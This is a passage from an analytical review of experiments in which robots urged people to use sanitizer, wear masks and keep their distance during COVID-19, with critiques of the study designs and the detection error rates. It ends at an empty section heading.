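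A robot may work largely because it is hard to overlook. Bjørn, Juul and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Speech and Movement on the Interaction*, tested this in a Wizard of Oz experiment with a mobile dispenser in the entrance hall of a Danish university. Movement had a bigger effect on whether people disinfected their hands than sound or no action at all. People who filled in a short questionnaire nevertheless expected the robot to talk because of how it looked.

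In *Don't Forget to Disinfect*, Keppel, Strauss and colleagues (2023) compared a paper sign with moving displays at a sanitizer dispenser they set up in a corridor of their institute in Germany. For one week the dispenser had only a paper sign reading "Please Disinfect!" In another week they added a large screen with a looping video of someone using the dispenser, and in another a projection of footprints moving across the floor towards it. In interviews with 30 passers-by, people found the video and the footprints more engaging than the paper sign alone. The interviews did not measure whether the displays led more people to use the sanitizer.

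Keppel and colleagues also cite earlier research in which sanitizer use fell over time after signs went up. Fading attention is therefore a problem for signs as well as robots. A robot that can change its phrases and movements might hold people's attention longer, but none of these studies compared such a robot with a sign.

For a simple reminder, a moving sign seems the obvious thing to try before buying a robot. A robot is easier to justify when it does something a sign cannot, such as correcting a child's technique at the sink or bringing the dispenser to people who would not walk over to it. Even then, the benefit depends on how much hand cleaning matters for the disease. Booker and colleagues point out that the CDC later played down the risk of catching COVID-19 from surfaces, which made sanitizer less important than masks and distancing.

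### Would a person do as well?

None of these studies compared a robot with a human greeter. The operator in Osaka could have spoken the phrases instead of pressing the buttons, which would have been an easy condition to add. A person can answer a question or notice that the bottle is empty. Some passers-by might find a person harder to ignore than a robot, while others might resent a stranger telling them what to do.

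Fournier and Berry, in *Effects of Response Cost and Socially-Assisted Interventions on Hand-Hygiene Behavior*, offer a possible model for such a comparison. They observed students at lunch in a university cafeteria through several phases, including a poster, a sanitizer dispenser and socially assisted interventions. Researchers could add a robot to a similar design and have a person deliver the same reminder on other days. They would need many more than three days for each condition and should publish each day's count.

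The comparison should also include the cost of staff, since a robot with an operator beside it saves no labour. An operator in another room would face less risk of infection, and one who supervised several entrances would also save labour. Tae and colleagues tested neither arrangement. Temi came closer to saving labour because it followed a programmed route and played its videos on a schedule, but the Hong Kong researchers did not report how much staff time it needed.

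## Robots that check masks at the door

A robot that checks masks has to look at each person and decide whether to praise them, remind them or turn them away. It can therefore misjudge someone, unlike a robot beside a sanitizer dispenser that says the same thing to everyone. Aymerich-Franch and Ferrer counted 67 deployments in which social robots enforced precautions. In May 2021, researchers at a university in Israel tested whether a mask-checking robot leads more people to wear masks. The results were promising but hard to interpret.

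### How the check works

Ben-Gurion University of the Negev required a mask in every building and a "green pass", proof of vaccination or recovery, to enter the campus. Liberman-Pincu, David and colleagues (2021), in *Comply with Me*, describe how they programmed Temi, the same model of robot as in the Hong Kong clinic, to check both at the entrance to the student centre:

1. Two rope barriers led people to the robot. Its screen showed a "click here" button, and nothing happened until somebody pressed it.
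2. The robot introduced itself and explained the rules.
3. It asked whether the person had a green pass. The person only had to say yes.
4. The person faced the camera while software classified their face as masked or unmasked.
5. The robot praised people who were wearing a mask and reminded the others to put one on. It then offered to escort them to wherever they were going in the building.

Amit David, one of the researchers, built the software as a student project. In the project's Hebrew summary, *יישום רובוטי לקורונה*, David says the robot asked people to leave if they did not confirm that they had a pass. But it could not make them leave, and many people walked past it.

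In September 2020, the South China Morning Post reported that an upgrade let the robot Pepper tell people whose mouth and nose were uncovered, "You have to always wear a mask properly", and thank them if they then put one on. *Improving Health and Safety Promotion with a Robotic Tool* (2023), by Sierra, Insuasty and colleagues, describes a Nao robot in Bogotá that refused entry to people without masks. Its lights turned red and it said, "Hello, your access is not granted, please use the face-mask".

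David's team trained a neural network on photographs of bare faces with masks drawn on by software. This makes it easy to get thousands of examples, but real masks slip below the nose or hang from one ear, so a network that does well on drawn masks may do worse at a real door.

*Design of Moral Interactions for Service Robots in Public Environments* (Edirisinghe, 2024) describes a simpler method. Robovie, a child-sized humanoid, patrolled a football club's shop in Osaka. It tracked people with a laser scanner and searched for their faces with a camera, using software trained only on faces without masks. If the scanner found a person but the camera found no face, the robot classified the person as masked. But the software also missed some bare faces, such as those seen from the side or with glasses, so the robot misclassified those people as masked.

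### Why so many warnings go to people in masks

A classifier that is usually right can still give many wrong warnings. Suppose 1,000 people come to a door, 870 of them wearing masks, and the classifier is right 95% of the time both for people with masks and for people without. These figures are assumptions, chosen to be close to results from Ben-Gurion and Bogotá.

- The software wrongly flags 5% of the 870 masked people, which is 43.5 on average.
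- It correctly flags 95% of the 130 unmasked people, which is 123.5.
- The robot therefore gives 167 warnings, and 43.5 of them, or 26%, go to people who are already wearing a mask.

It also lets in six or seven people without masks. In general, if m is the share of people wearing masks and a is the accuracy for both groups, the share of warnings that are false is m(1 − a) / [m(1 − a) + (1 − m)a]. It rises steeply as masks become more common:

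| Assumed share wearing masks | False warnings per 1,000 people | Correct warnings per 1,000 people | Share of warnings that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 31 | 361 | 8% |
| 87% | 43.5 | 123.5 | 26% |
| 98% | 49 | 19 | 72% |

The software is equally accurate in all three rows, but it misjudges more masked people when nearly everyone wears a mask. The robot is therefore most irritating in places where there is hardly anyone without a mask for it to catch.

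At the Osaka shop, the robot encountered 175 people with masks and only four without over 13 days in November and December 2020. It judged 152 of the 179 correctly, or 85%, although Edirisinghe reports 86.6%. If it recognised all four people without masks, the 27 people it misjudged were all wearing masks, and 27 of its 31 warnings (87%) were false. If it missed any of the four, the share of false warnings was even higher.

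A human operator in another room confirmed each judgement before the robot spoke, so no customer received a false warning. ATR, the research institute that ran the trial, presents the robot partly as an answer to labour shortages in its announcement, *Field trial of the shop assistant robot has started!* (2020), so the operator's workload matters. Confirming masks took about 16 minutes in nearly 27 hours of service, but the operator had to be available throughout. Edirisinghe cites earlier work in which one person controlled up to four robots.

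The trial had so few unmasked customers that it provides little evidence about compliance. The robot asked four people to put on a mask, and three did, including a father who pulled his up from his chin and a boy whose mother took one from her bag and put it on him. The fourth, a preschool-age girl, walked away. In interviews, 27 of 30 customers approved of the robot giving such reminders, but none of the 30 had received one.

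Edirisinghe then tested the software on 15 hired shoppers, checking each three times with a mask and three times without. It recognised 34 of 45 bare faces and 32 of 45 masked ones. At those rates, the 1,000 people in the first example would receive about 251 false warnings and 98 correct ones.

Face detection also does not work equally well for everyone. Dooley, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection*, tested commercial and academic systems and generally found more errors in photographs of people who were older, looked masculine or had darker skin, and in dim light. Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026), in *WIDER-FAIR*, found that detection was still notably worse for the faces of Black people. Neither study tested mask checks, and the effect of a missed face depends on the robot's design. Robovie would assume that the person was masked and say nothing, while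 a robot that must find a face before it lets anyone in would keep that person waiting.

### The experiment at Ben-Gurion University

Liberman-Pincu and colleagues filmed 60 people entering the student centre when Temi was at the entrance and 60 when there was no robot. With the robot there, 52 of 60 wore a mask (87%), compared with 37 of 60 without it (62%), a difference of 25 percentage points. If everyone had behaved independently, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 10 to 40 points. As in the Osaka corridor, the uncertainty is larger than that, because some people arrived in groups of up to seven and the researchers observed all 60 people in the robot group on a single day.

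The researchers counted everyone who came in wearing a mask, including people who had it on before they saw the robot, so the figures do not show how many people changed their behavior. Some clearly did. One student had a mask on her wrist and put it on when Temi reminded her, and a student waiting behind her then took out his own and put it on.

Nearly half of the people, 28 of 60, avoided the robot. Some walked past as if it were not there, and others slipped around the ropes. One man started down the roped path, noticed the robot, then backed out and went in by the side. Only eight people entered without a mask, so at least 20 of the 28 avoiders must have worn one. They may have arrived in masks or put them on when they saw the robot. The robot's questions can't have influenced them much, because they never answered any.

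Few of the 32 people who started the dialogue finished it, but the paper gives conflicting counts. One passage gives 12, and another gives 23 among just the 33 people who arrived when there was a queue. The 23 probably started the dialogue rather than finished it, because the paper's significance test compares them with 10 people who started it when there was no queue. However, 23 and 10 make 33, not 32. In the later sessions about one person in five finished, which also fits 12 out of 60 much better.

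The mask check came near the end of the dialogue, so some people probably gave up before the software had checked for a mask. Three of those who quit seemed confused about what to do. The researchers concluded that the text was too long and that the robot should ask the first question instead of waiting for someone to press a button. In a later questionnaire, one person pointed out that a touch screen was an odd choice in a pandemic.

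The researchers also sometimes had someone stand in the queue so that others would join. Anyone who put on a mask behind this person may have been copying them rather than obeying the robot.

### What was the robot compared with?

The usefulness of the 25-point difference depends on the 60 people in the control group, but the paper gives few details about them. It does not say when the researchers filmed them. It says that ropes and two cameras were in place "for all sessions", but describes the ropes as leading people to the robot, which would make no sense on a day without one.

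David's summary gives the same 62% and 87% and describes the comparison as one with "the usual situation", so people in the control group may have walked in as they always did, with no ropes and no queue. If so, the ropes could account for some of the difference, because they slow people down and show that there is some kind of check ahead. The day could also matter, because campus was quiet that month, with most classes cancelled or online, and the mix of people going to the cafeteria or the office supply shop could easily have changed from one day to the next.

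The two accounts also differ about the filming. According to the paper, large signs near the entrance told people they would be recorded. David describes hidden cameras and says people learned about the experiment only after dealing with the robot. Both could be true if the signs mentioned recording but not the experiment. If the signs were up only on robot days, they may have encouraged some people to put on a mask.

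A better comparison would keep the ropes, signs, cameras and extra in place all the time and switch the robot on and off over many days. Another condition could replace the robot with a sign on a stand at the front of the queue.

### Flashing lights

For the second study, the researchers shortened the text, had the robot open with a question and brought it back for two more days. They filmed 101 people passing the plain robot on one day and 120 passing it on the other day, when it had red and blue lights like a police car's. The study had no group without a robot, so it cannot confirm the first result.

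| | Plain robot (101 people) | Flashing lights (120 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Started the dialogue | 33 (33%) | 61 (51%) |
| Finished it | 21 (21%) | 20 (17%) |
| Asked for an escort | 16 (16%) | 8 (7%) |
| Ignored or evaded the robot | 51 (50%) | 59 (49%) |
| Wore a mask | 85 (84%) | printed as 101 (92.5%) |

The lights got more people to start talking to the robot, but did not get more to finish, and about half of the people avoided it on each day. Liberman-Pincu and colleagues found no significant difference in mask wearing, but one of their figures for the day with the lights must be wrong. They give both 101 people and 92.5% for a group of 120, but 101 people would be 84%, the same as without the lights, and 92.5% would be 111 people.

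The correct number is probably 111, since the paper describes mask wearing as slightly higher with the lights. The difference would then be about eight percentage points, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051). If 101 is correct, the lights made no difference. Each version of the robot ran for only one day, so even a significant result could have come from the day rather than the lights.

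### Reminder, deterrence or authority

Liberman-Pincu and colleagues say they could not tell why people put on their masks. The robot may have reminded people who had forgotten, or deterred people who worried that it would report them or make a scene. People may also have accepted it as a representative of the university, with the right to tell them what to do. In all three cases, the film would show only a person putting on a mask and going in.

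The lights do not help to separate these explanations, because they make the robot easier to notice, which helps a reminder, but also look like police lights. In a separate part of the study, 47 people each watched one of three videos of the robot and rated it on a five-point scale. The plain robot scored 2.3 for authority and 1.1 for threat. Adding lights raised these scores to 3.0 and 2.1. A large university logo raised authority more, to 3.4, and threat less, to 1.6. The logo is therefore a better way to test authority, but the groups were too small for firm conclusions, and COVID-19 restrictions prevented another live trial.

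If the robot works as a reminder, it should keep working as long as people notice it and have a mask with them, but a deterrent effect should fade once regular visitors learn that nothing happens to people who walk past. Edirisinghe's review of earlier research gives some reason to expect that fading, because people tend to obey robots less than they obey humans, and some who know that a robot is monitoring them decide it isn't capable enough to get them into trouble. The study covered only three days at one entrance, which was too short a time to see any such change.

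Trust in authority might last longer, especially if staff back the robot up. David reports that most people who filled in a questionnaire saw the robot as innovative, professional and authoritative. This fits the authority explanation, but people who see a robot as authoritative may still put on a mask only because they had forgotten it.

### The robot in Bogotá

Sierra and colleagues, at universities in Bristol and Bogotá, wanted a robot that could check that people followed safety rules in laboratories and factories as well as during a pandemic. They tested the Nao robot with 50 people at an engineering school in Bogotá, using a separate webcam because the robot's own camera was too poor. When the software detected a correctly worn mask, the robot's lights turned green and it said, "Hello, you can pass".

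The robot gave the right response in 95.45% of cases, and 97.5% of people followed its instruction. Neither percentage matches a whole number of people out of 50. They would fit 42 of 44 and 39 of 40, so the researchers may have left some people out of each calculation.

The second figure, which is close to perfect compliance, combines people the robot told to put on a mask with people it told to go in, so it doesn't show how many put on a mask when told to. Someone already wearing a mask follows the instruction "you can pass" just by walking on. The participants had also signed a consent form that explained the purpose of the experiment, and the experiment had no comparison without the robot. Sierra and colleagues call for future studies to compare the robot with written signs and instructions from people.

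Caps interfered with the robot's mask detection, and people became impatient while they waited for a result. One participant tried the robot without a mask, then with one, and then with a hand over the face, which the software failed to recognise. Another was wearing a mask incorrectly and adjusted it before going on, even though the robot had approved it. Perhaps being checked was enough to make the participant think about the mask.

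### Asking people why they would comply

In *More Than Trust*, Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024) asked people whether they would comply with a robot and why. Many studies instead treat obedience to a robot as a sign of trust and then ask participants whether they trusted it, which may put the idea into their heads.

Three small studies, with 46, 50 and 50 people, looked at responses to a stranger's robot making one of three requests: to follow it during a fire alarm, to hand over an identity document, or to unplug a cable from another robot. In the first, people watched videos and gave interviews, and in the other two they answered questions online.

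Some people would have followed the robot in a fire because they felt they had no choice. One wrote, "I have no idea where else i would be expected to go". Others found it reassuring to think that a fire marshal or another responsible person was behind the machine. Some invented a job for the robot that made its request reasonable, such as checking visitors for security reasons. Others compared it with robots they knew from films. The researchers conclude that compliance does not necessarily mean trust.

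The request for identification is the closest to a check at the door. In the third study, only 26% said they would hand over their document, rising to 38% if a security guard had deployed the robot. The difference is six people, and the figures measure stated intention rather than behaviour. Asking for a mask is a much smaller request, because people keep the mask, already know the rule, and risk little by obeying a robot that turns out to have no authority.

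None of the three requests involved masks, so these percentages don't show how many people would put one on. But the answers suggest another explanation for the Ben-Gurion result. Some people may have thought the robot controlled the entrance and that they could not get in without a mask, even though others were walking around it. The researchers could have checked by asking people as they entered what they thought the robot would do if they refused.

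## Robots that ask people to keep their distance

A robot at a door can check masks one person at a time, but distance is harder to check because it depends on where several people are at the same moment. In 2020, researchers built two robots that looked for people standing too close together, went up to them and asked them to move apart. Both robots could find such people, but there is little evidence that people moved apart when asked. A third team found that a robot giving this advice may draw people together.

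### From camera to message

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Autonomous Social Distancing in Urban Environments using a Quadruped Robot*, describe a four-legged robot that looks like a dog and speaks its advice. Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues (2020), in *COVID-Robot*, describe a small wheeled robot from the University of Maryland that shows its advice on a 15-inch screen. The Maryland team reported further tests a year later. The computer scientist Dinesh Manocha worked on both robots, and they follow much the same steps:

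1. **Find the people.** A neural network draws a box around each person in the camera image, and the software follows each person from one image to the next.
2. **Estimate where each person is.** The Maryland robot has a depth camera, which records how far away each point in the image is. The four-legged robot combines four ordinary cameras with a laser scanner.
3. **Compute the distance between every pair of people.**
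4. **Flag the pairs that are too close.** The Maryland robot flags two people who stay within 6 feet (about 2 metres) of each other for five seconds, so that people who merely pass each other do not count.
5. **Join the pairs into groups.** If the robot flags persons 1 and 2, 1 and 3, 2 and 3, and 4 and 5, it has found a group of three and a group of two.
6. **Choose a group.** The Maryland robot starts with the largest group that is standing still. The four-legged robot scores each possible route by the energy it needs, minus points for the people and groups it would reach, and takes the route with the lowest score.
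7. **Approach without hitting anyone.** A robot in a crowd can freeze because its software finds no safe path. The Maryland robot predicts where people are about to walk and steers around that area.
8. **Deliver the message.** The four-legged robot plays a recorded voice once it is within about 5 metres. The Maryland robot's screen first shows the estimated distance between the people, then asks them to stay apart.

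The Maryland robot works out a person's position from two numbers. One is the distance d from the camera, which the software gets by averaging the nearest 10% of the depth readings inside the person's box. The other is the angle ψ, which depends on how far the box is from the middle of the image. The person's position is then x = d cos ψ (how far ahead of the robot) and y = d sin ψ (how far to the side). For two people at (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), the formula is:

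distance = √[(x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²]

The 2020 paper leaves out the squares, apparently by mistake, and the 2021 paper restores them.

Because the software forms groups by joining pairs, five people queuing 1.5 metres apart would count as a single group, although the first and last are 6 metres from each other. The software would rank this queue above four friends in a huddle, since it ranks groups by the number of people, regardless of how close they are.

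### False alarms near two metres

In *COVID surveillance robot*, Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues (2021) found that their software placed people up to 0.3 metres from where they stood. Its estimates of the distance between two people were wrong by about 0.1 metres on average. The researchers consider these errors acceptable. The errors hardly matter when people stand shoulder to shoulder, but when two people are close to the distancing limit, a small error can change whether they get a warning.

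Suppose two people each stand 3.5 metres from the robot, one 17.5 degrees to the left and the other 17.5 degrees to the right. They are 2.1 metres apart, so the robot should leave them alone. If the software places each of them 0.3 metres too close to the robot, its estimate of the distance between them falls to 1.92 metres and it flags them. This could happen if both were holding something out in front of them, because the software uses the nearest readings.

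The average error gives a rough idea of how often the software would get such cases wrong. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on the true distance, with an average size of 0.1 metres, the chances are:

| True distance | Chance that a single estimate is under 2 metres |
|---|---|
| 1.8 m | 94% |
| 1.9 m | 79% |
| 2.0 m | 50% |
| 2.1 m | 21% |
| 2.2 m | 6% |

The people most at risk of a false alarm are therefore those who try to follow the rule exactly. In a queue where floor markings put everyone 2 metres apart, half of the estimates would be too low. A warning limit of 1.7 metres would reduce false alarms to about 1% of estimates, but the robot would then usually miss people standing 1.8 metres apart.

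The five-second rule may not solve the problem, because the errors are unlikely to vary at random from one check to the next. Sathyamoorthy and colleagues found that they depend on how far away a person is and which way the person is facing, and neither changes much while people stand still. Two people who are far enough apart could therefore look too close for the whole five seconds. Even if the errors were random, the rule would make the robot miss people who really were too close. Each check takes about 0.16 seconds, so the software can make about 30 in five seconds. People 2.1 metres apart would almost never stay under the limit for all 30 checks, but neither would people 1.9 metres apart.

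Families and couples are probably a bigger source of unwanted warnings. The 2020 paper defines social distancing as keeping 6 feet between people from different households, but the robot cannot tell who lives together. The five-second rule makes this worse because it filters out strangers who brush past each other and leaves people who stay together, many of whom will be relatives or friends. In Maryland Today's *Sci-Fi Social Distancing?*, Manocha gives the example of a robot trying to break up a family. The four-legged robot's software doesn't deal with this problem either.

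### What the tests measured

Both teams tested how well their robots found people and moved among them, but only Fan and colleagues looked at how the public responded.

| | Four-legged robot | Maryland robot |
|---|---|---|
| Finding people who are too close | No error figures | Detection scores of 88% to 96.5% with walking volunteers and a wall camera |
| Moving among people | Almost no collisions in half-hour runs with six people in a space of about 4 m by 4 m | Reached every standing pair it detected |
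| Effect on people's behaviour | About half followed the advice, with no comparison group | Not measured |

In the main Maryland test, two people stood close together at one of 40 spots in a laboratory. A wall camera monitored 20 of the spots and the robot monitored the other 20. When the robot stayed in one place, it detected the pair at 10 of its 20 spots. This fell to seven when one person half hid the other, and to three when more than half of a person was hidden. When the robot drove back and forth across the room, it detected the pair at all 20 spots because it eventually got a clear view.

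Sathyamoorthy and colleagues report an equal number of "enforcements". They count an enforcement whenever the robot went to people it had detected, even if those people ignored it.

In another test, two to six people walked around for a minute at a time while the robot and the wall camera looked for groups. The scores of 88% to 96.5% are the number of breaches detected divided by the actual number, so a false alarm could offset a missed breach. Every trial included at least one pair walking together, so the test does not show how often the system would raise an alarm when everyone was keeping their distance.

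Moving groups are also hard to catch. The robot's top speed was 0.65 metres per second, about half of normal walking pace, so most people could outwalk it. When someone walked across its field of view at 1 metre per second, it lost track of them about three seconds into a five-second walk. The wall camera helped it follow people who turned suddenly, but only within the area the camera covered.

According to a press release in Scimex's *This robot can remind people to social distance in crowds* (2021), volunteers acted out the social distancing breaches, and further research is needed on how robots affect people's behaviour in crowds. Sathyamoorthy and colleagues say they could not test the robot in crowded public places because of COVID-19 restrictions.

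Even without a pandemic, few robots of this kind are tested in public places. *Walking with Robots* (2026), a study of cleaning robots at an airport, notes that most research on how robots should move among people still takes place in simulations and laboratories. People in public places behave in ways that volunteers are unlikely to act out. *Evaluation of Socially-Aware Robot Navigation* gives the example of young children who deliberately blocked a robot's way.

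Fan and colleagues give no figures for how accurately the four-legged robot measured distance. They admit that its estimates of people's positions were "not very accurate", but argue that it could still recognise a gathering. The software links people who are at what they call a warning or dangerous distance, and treats each linked cluster as a possible crowd. This is a sensible way to find a crowd, because an error in one person's position matters little, but it is less useful for deciding whether two people are 1.9 or 2.1 metres apart.

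### About half followed the advice

Fan and colleagues took the four-legged robot to a university campus and a park. About half of the people who interacted with it followed its suggestions. Most of the others glanced at it and walked away, and some stopped to look.

Fan and colleagues do not report how many people moved apart, how far they moved or how long they stayed apart. The trial also had no comparison group, so it cannot show how many would have moved apart anyway. People in a park often gather and then disperse, and the robot was programmed to approach them when they were close together. Some of those groups would have thinned out within a minute without the robot, and the paper's photographs of crowds before and after it arrived cannot rule this out. Fan and colleagues conclude that the robot successfully kept people apart, which is more than the trial can support.

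There were no COVID-19 patients in the city at the time. Fan and colleagues think this made people less likely to comply, and most of those who ignored the advice did say that keeping apart was unnecessary because the pandemic was not severe. The robot might well do better during an outbreak, but a recorded reminder is unlikely to persuade people who see no need to keep apart.

Before the trial, the researchers asked 218 adults, mostly students and staff at a Chinese university, to watch videos of the robot and imagine being in the scene. Each person heard one of four voices. Trust in the robot averaged between 3.9 and 4.2 out of 5, on a scale that included the statement "I would follow the advice that the surveillance robot gives me". Yet half of the people the robot met in the park and on the campus ignored it. They were a different group from those surveyed, so the results are not directly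 comparable.

### When the robot draws a crowd

McCaffrey, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *Can Robots Be Used to Encourage Social Distancing?*, studied whether robots could persuade people to follow distancing guidelines. Their results suggest that social robots are not effective at this. The researchers also warn that some persuasive strategies may backfire, because the robot's novelty encourages pedestrians to approach and cluster around it.

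The paper is a four-page late-breaking report, a conference format for early findings, and its conclusions are cautious. It is better evidence that crowding can happen than of how often it does. Crowding is a particular problem for a robot that asks people to keep their distance, because it is what the robot is meant to prevent. A robot that reminds people to use hand sanitizer may still get some of them to clean their hands even if it draws a crowd.

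In September 2020, Boing Boing's *Quadruped robot patrols sidewalks to urge social distancing* (2020) had already commented that the four-legged robot was "more likely to attract crowds, not disperse them". That was a blogger's guess, but it gets some support from Fan and colleagues' interviews, in which many people said that the robot looked like something from science fiction and that they were very curious about it.

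Before the pandemic, shops and malls could treat this curiosity as an advantage. *Behavioral Assessment of a Humanoid Robot When Attracting Pedestrians in a Mall* describes an experiment in the summer of 2019 in which researchers tried to get people to stop in a corridor and listen to a robot. A 2021 version of the paper reports that the robot's dancing made a significant number of people stop, but they did not listen to its talk for long. In a pandemic, this would be a problem because people would crowd around the robot and leave before hearing why they should keep their distance.

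People sometimes avoid robots instead of gathering around them. At Ben-Gurion University, nearly half of the people entering the student centre avoided the mask-checking robot. It blocked the way in and asked questions, which may be less inviting than dancing. *Come Closer* (2023) found that people's distance from a stationary robot in a public setting depended on the personality it displayed.

The Maryland robot could make crowding worse. Its software counts everyone who stands too close together, including people who have come to look at the robot, and the robot starts with the largest group. According to Sathyamoorthy and colleagues, it stays with a group until everyone in it is far enough apart. A robot surrounded by curious people would stay with them, although driving away might disperse them faster. The screen may add to the problem because people have to come fairly close to read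 it, while they can hear a voice from further away.

### How both results could be true

In one trial, about half of the people followed a robot's advice to keep their distance, but McCaffrey and colleagues concluded that robots do not work for getting people to do so. These results may conflict less than they seem to, because a robot can persuade some of the people it speaks to to move apart and still bring more people together overall.

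Suppose a robot approaches ten pairs of people who are standing too close together, and five of the pairs move apart. If four strangers then gather within 2 metres of one another to watch, they form six new close pairs. Six onlookers would form 15, because n people standing that close together form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Half of the people approached would have followed the advice, but more pairs would be too close than before. Fan and colleagues report only what happened to the people the robot interacted with, so their trial would not have detected this.

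Movement could also explain some of the difference. The four-legged robot went to groups that had already formed and spoke from a few metres away, whereas McCaffrey and colleagues describe pedestrians going to the robot. People have less time to gather around a robot that walks on after speaking than around one that stays in place. However, a robot that approaches people may make them uncomfortable, and friends who leave together to avoid it are still close to each other. Some of the people Fan and colleagues interviewed said they walked away because the robot did not seem friendly enough.

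In *Making Appearances*, Joosse, Lohse and colleagues (2021) found that people are more lenient when a robot breaks a social norm than when a person does. This could help a distancing robot, which has to approach strangers to correct them. The same leniency could also mean people don't step back from a robot as they would from a pushy stranger.

A robot's audience has room to spread out in a park, but in a narrow corridor even a small audience forces others to squeeze past. As the novelty wears off, the robot should draw smaller crowds, but fewer people may listen to it.

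Some robots might avoid the problem by not asking for attention. The Maryland team considered a robot that moves smoothly through a crowd and nudges people apart, which Maryland Today describes as a way to "herd" them. Banisetty and Williams, who also worked on McCaffrey's study, examined how bystanders perceive a robot that keeps 6 feet away from people and so implicitly shows disapproval of those who break the rule. This robot sets a good example, but bystanders' opinions of it do not show whether anyone kept further apart because of it.

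### Measuring the distance between people

Researchers found practical ways to measure distancing in public without robots. *Face masks increase compliance with physical distancing recommendations during the COVID-19 pandemic* describes an experiment in Berlin in April 2020. Experimenters tossed a coin to decide whether to wear a mask, then joined the end of a queue outside a shop or post office. When the next customer arrived, they measured the gap with a mobile app. They did this 300 times in 21 places, and people kept further away when the experimenter wore a mask. The coin toss makes this result much easier to trust than one from a trial with no comparison group.

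*Practical behavioural solutions to COVID-19* reports a supermarket experiment in which customers wore sensors that recorded how far apart they were. Over seven days the researchers varied the signs, the rules about shopping carts and the rewards for customers. These measures are simpler alternatives to a robot, and a sign on the floor is unlikely to draw a crowd.

The robot teams could have collected similar data with equipment they already had. Both robots estimated the distance between people to decide whom to approach, so they could also have recorded how that distance changed after the message. A better trial would randomly assign the robot to speak to a group, approach in silence or stay away. Wall cameras would record everyone nearby in all three cases, including onlookers. The silent approach would help separate the effect of the words from the effect of being approached by a robot.

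Such a trial should also include a wall camera with a loudspeaker. In the Maryland laboratory, the camera detected people standing too close at all 20 spots in its view, even when one person mostly hid the other. Sathyamoorthy and colleagues say they added a robot because a camera cannot go to people and ask them to move apart. A loudspeaker could deliver the same message immediately, without an unfamiliar machine for people to gather around. It might be easier to ignore than a robot, but none of these teams compared the two.

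## How wording, gesture and manner affect the response

A robot can present the same advice about masks as a lesson, a joke or a telling-off. Designers also choose how fast it talks, how it moves and how close it comes. Researchers have tested several of these choices, using robots that explained the precautions or tried to persuade people to follow advice. Most of the persuasion experiments relied on videos or questionnaires, which is a serious weakness because in one case a live experiment gave nearly the opposite result to an earlier video study of the same kind of appeal.

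### A five-minute lesson from Nao

Some people do not follow health advice because they cannot understand or remember it. *A Robot-Mediated Activity Using the Nao Robot to Promote COVID-19 Precautionary Measures* cites a 2020 study at a Japanese dementia centre, where about 62% of patients with Alzheimer's disease did not recognise there was a pandemic and about 75% did not wear a mask properly by themselves. Lauriane Blavette and colleagues in Paris wanted to create a lesson that such patients could follow, and tried it between July and December 2020 at a memory clinic and a rehabilitation day hospital.

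They took the content from official public health advice and wrote it in short, simple sentences. They slowed Nao's speech to 75% of its normal speed and turned the volume up to the maximum. The robot, which is 58 centimetres tall, stood on the floor in front of one to three seated people and followed this script:

1. Nao introduced itself from about 2.5 metres away as an assistant to the hospital staff. It said, "I'm going to get a little closer to you", and walked to about 1.5 metres.
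2. It explained five precautions: wearing a mask correctly, greeting people without touching them, staying at least 1.5 metres apart, coughing or sneezing into the elbow, and cleaning hands often. It matched the words with gestures where it could, such as miming hand washing or a cough into its elbow.
3. It repeated the five precautions briefly and asked whether people had understood or wanted to hear anything again.
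4. It wished them a pleasant day.

Masks were the hardest precaution to demonstrate. Nao has only three fingers on each hand, so it could not put on a mask or even mime hooking the elastic behind its ears. The researchers put a mask on the robot and had it point to the mask. This shows where a mask goes but not how to put one on, which a person with a poor memory may most need to see. The noise of the robot's motors when it moved also sometimes covered its voice, so a gesture meant to make a sentence clearer could make it harder to hear.

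Blavette and colleagues had planned for Nao to handle the question at the end by itself. This worked in a quiet laboratory, but in the hospital waiting room the robot could not make out what people said, so an operator took over. A second researcher sat with the participants to encourage them and explain things. The lesson needed two staff for at most three listeners, and the researchers acknowledge that this would be expensive on a larger scale.

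### Did people understand the lesson?

The 124 people who completed the session were 45 older patients with an average age of 82, 39 people accompanying patients, and 40 health professionals. They answered mostly yes-or-no questions.

| | Patients | Accompanying persons |
|---|---|---|
| Already familiar with the precautions | 60% | 90% |
| Enjoyed the activity | 98% | 97% |
| Said they had understood it | 83% | 97% |
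| Said they had learned something | 66% | 46% |

These are people's own judgements. The researchers did not ask anyone to name the five precautions, either straight afterwards or a week later, and they did not check what people did after leaving. The last row also includes people who learned something about robots rather than COVID-19, such as the patient who answered, "I learned that with a robot, you can educate yourself."

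Videos of 20 participants provide a little evidence about behaviour. Thirteen imitated the robot, Nao, although waving hello to it counted as imitation. Five adjusted their mask or checked that it was on properly while Nao was telling them how a mask should fit. This is a useful response, but nobody recorded how many people do the same when a nurse or a video tells them.

The study is least informative about patients with cognitive disorders, who most needed the lesson. The researchers say that some patients probably had such a disorder, but they do not report those patients' answers separately. They also stopped the session early for two people with major neurocognitive disorders who did not seem to follow it, so the 83% excludes them. For people with severe difficulties, the researchers suggest a simpler lesson that covers one precaution and relies mainly on gestures.

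### Do gestures help?

To find out what gestures add, researchers need to compare two versions of a lesson that use the same words, only one of which includes gestures. The Paris team had a single version, in which Nao gestured, came closer, made jokes and spoke slowly. Even if patients had remembered everything, the team couldn't have known which of these helped. *Designing Persuasive Social Robots for Health Behavior Change* (2026), a systematic review, found that designers of health robots use many such techniques. In nine of the studies it covers (24%), the robot was meant to build a social bond with users, for example by using their names. Five had the robot make eye contact, and four had it move closer.

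Researchers in Japan compared the same words with and without gestures, but for anger rather than health advice. They used ERICA, an android that looks like a woman and has a movable face. Fifty Americans watched videos in which ERICA spoke angry sentences with its arms still or with one of five arm gestures. Every gesture made ERICA seem angrier than it did with its arms still. However, viewers always saw the version without gestures first, so they may have rated the later clips against it. The study also tested how well a robot shows emotion, and looking angrier does not necessarily make a robot's advice easier to understand.

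Gestures do not seem to make up for a robot's mistakes. Humanoid Guide's *Pepper robot trust study finds social gestures can backfire* describes an experiment at Drexel University in which errors by the robot Pepper reduced people's trust whether or not it used social gestures. Exploratory results suggested that people held the errors against Pepper more when it used gestures, as if a person had let them down.

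### Strong and weak arguments

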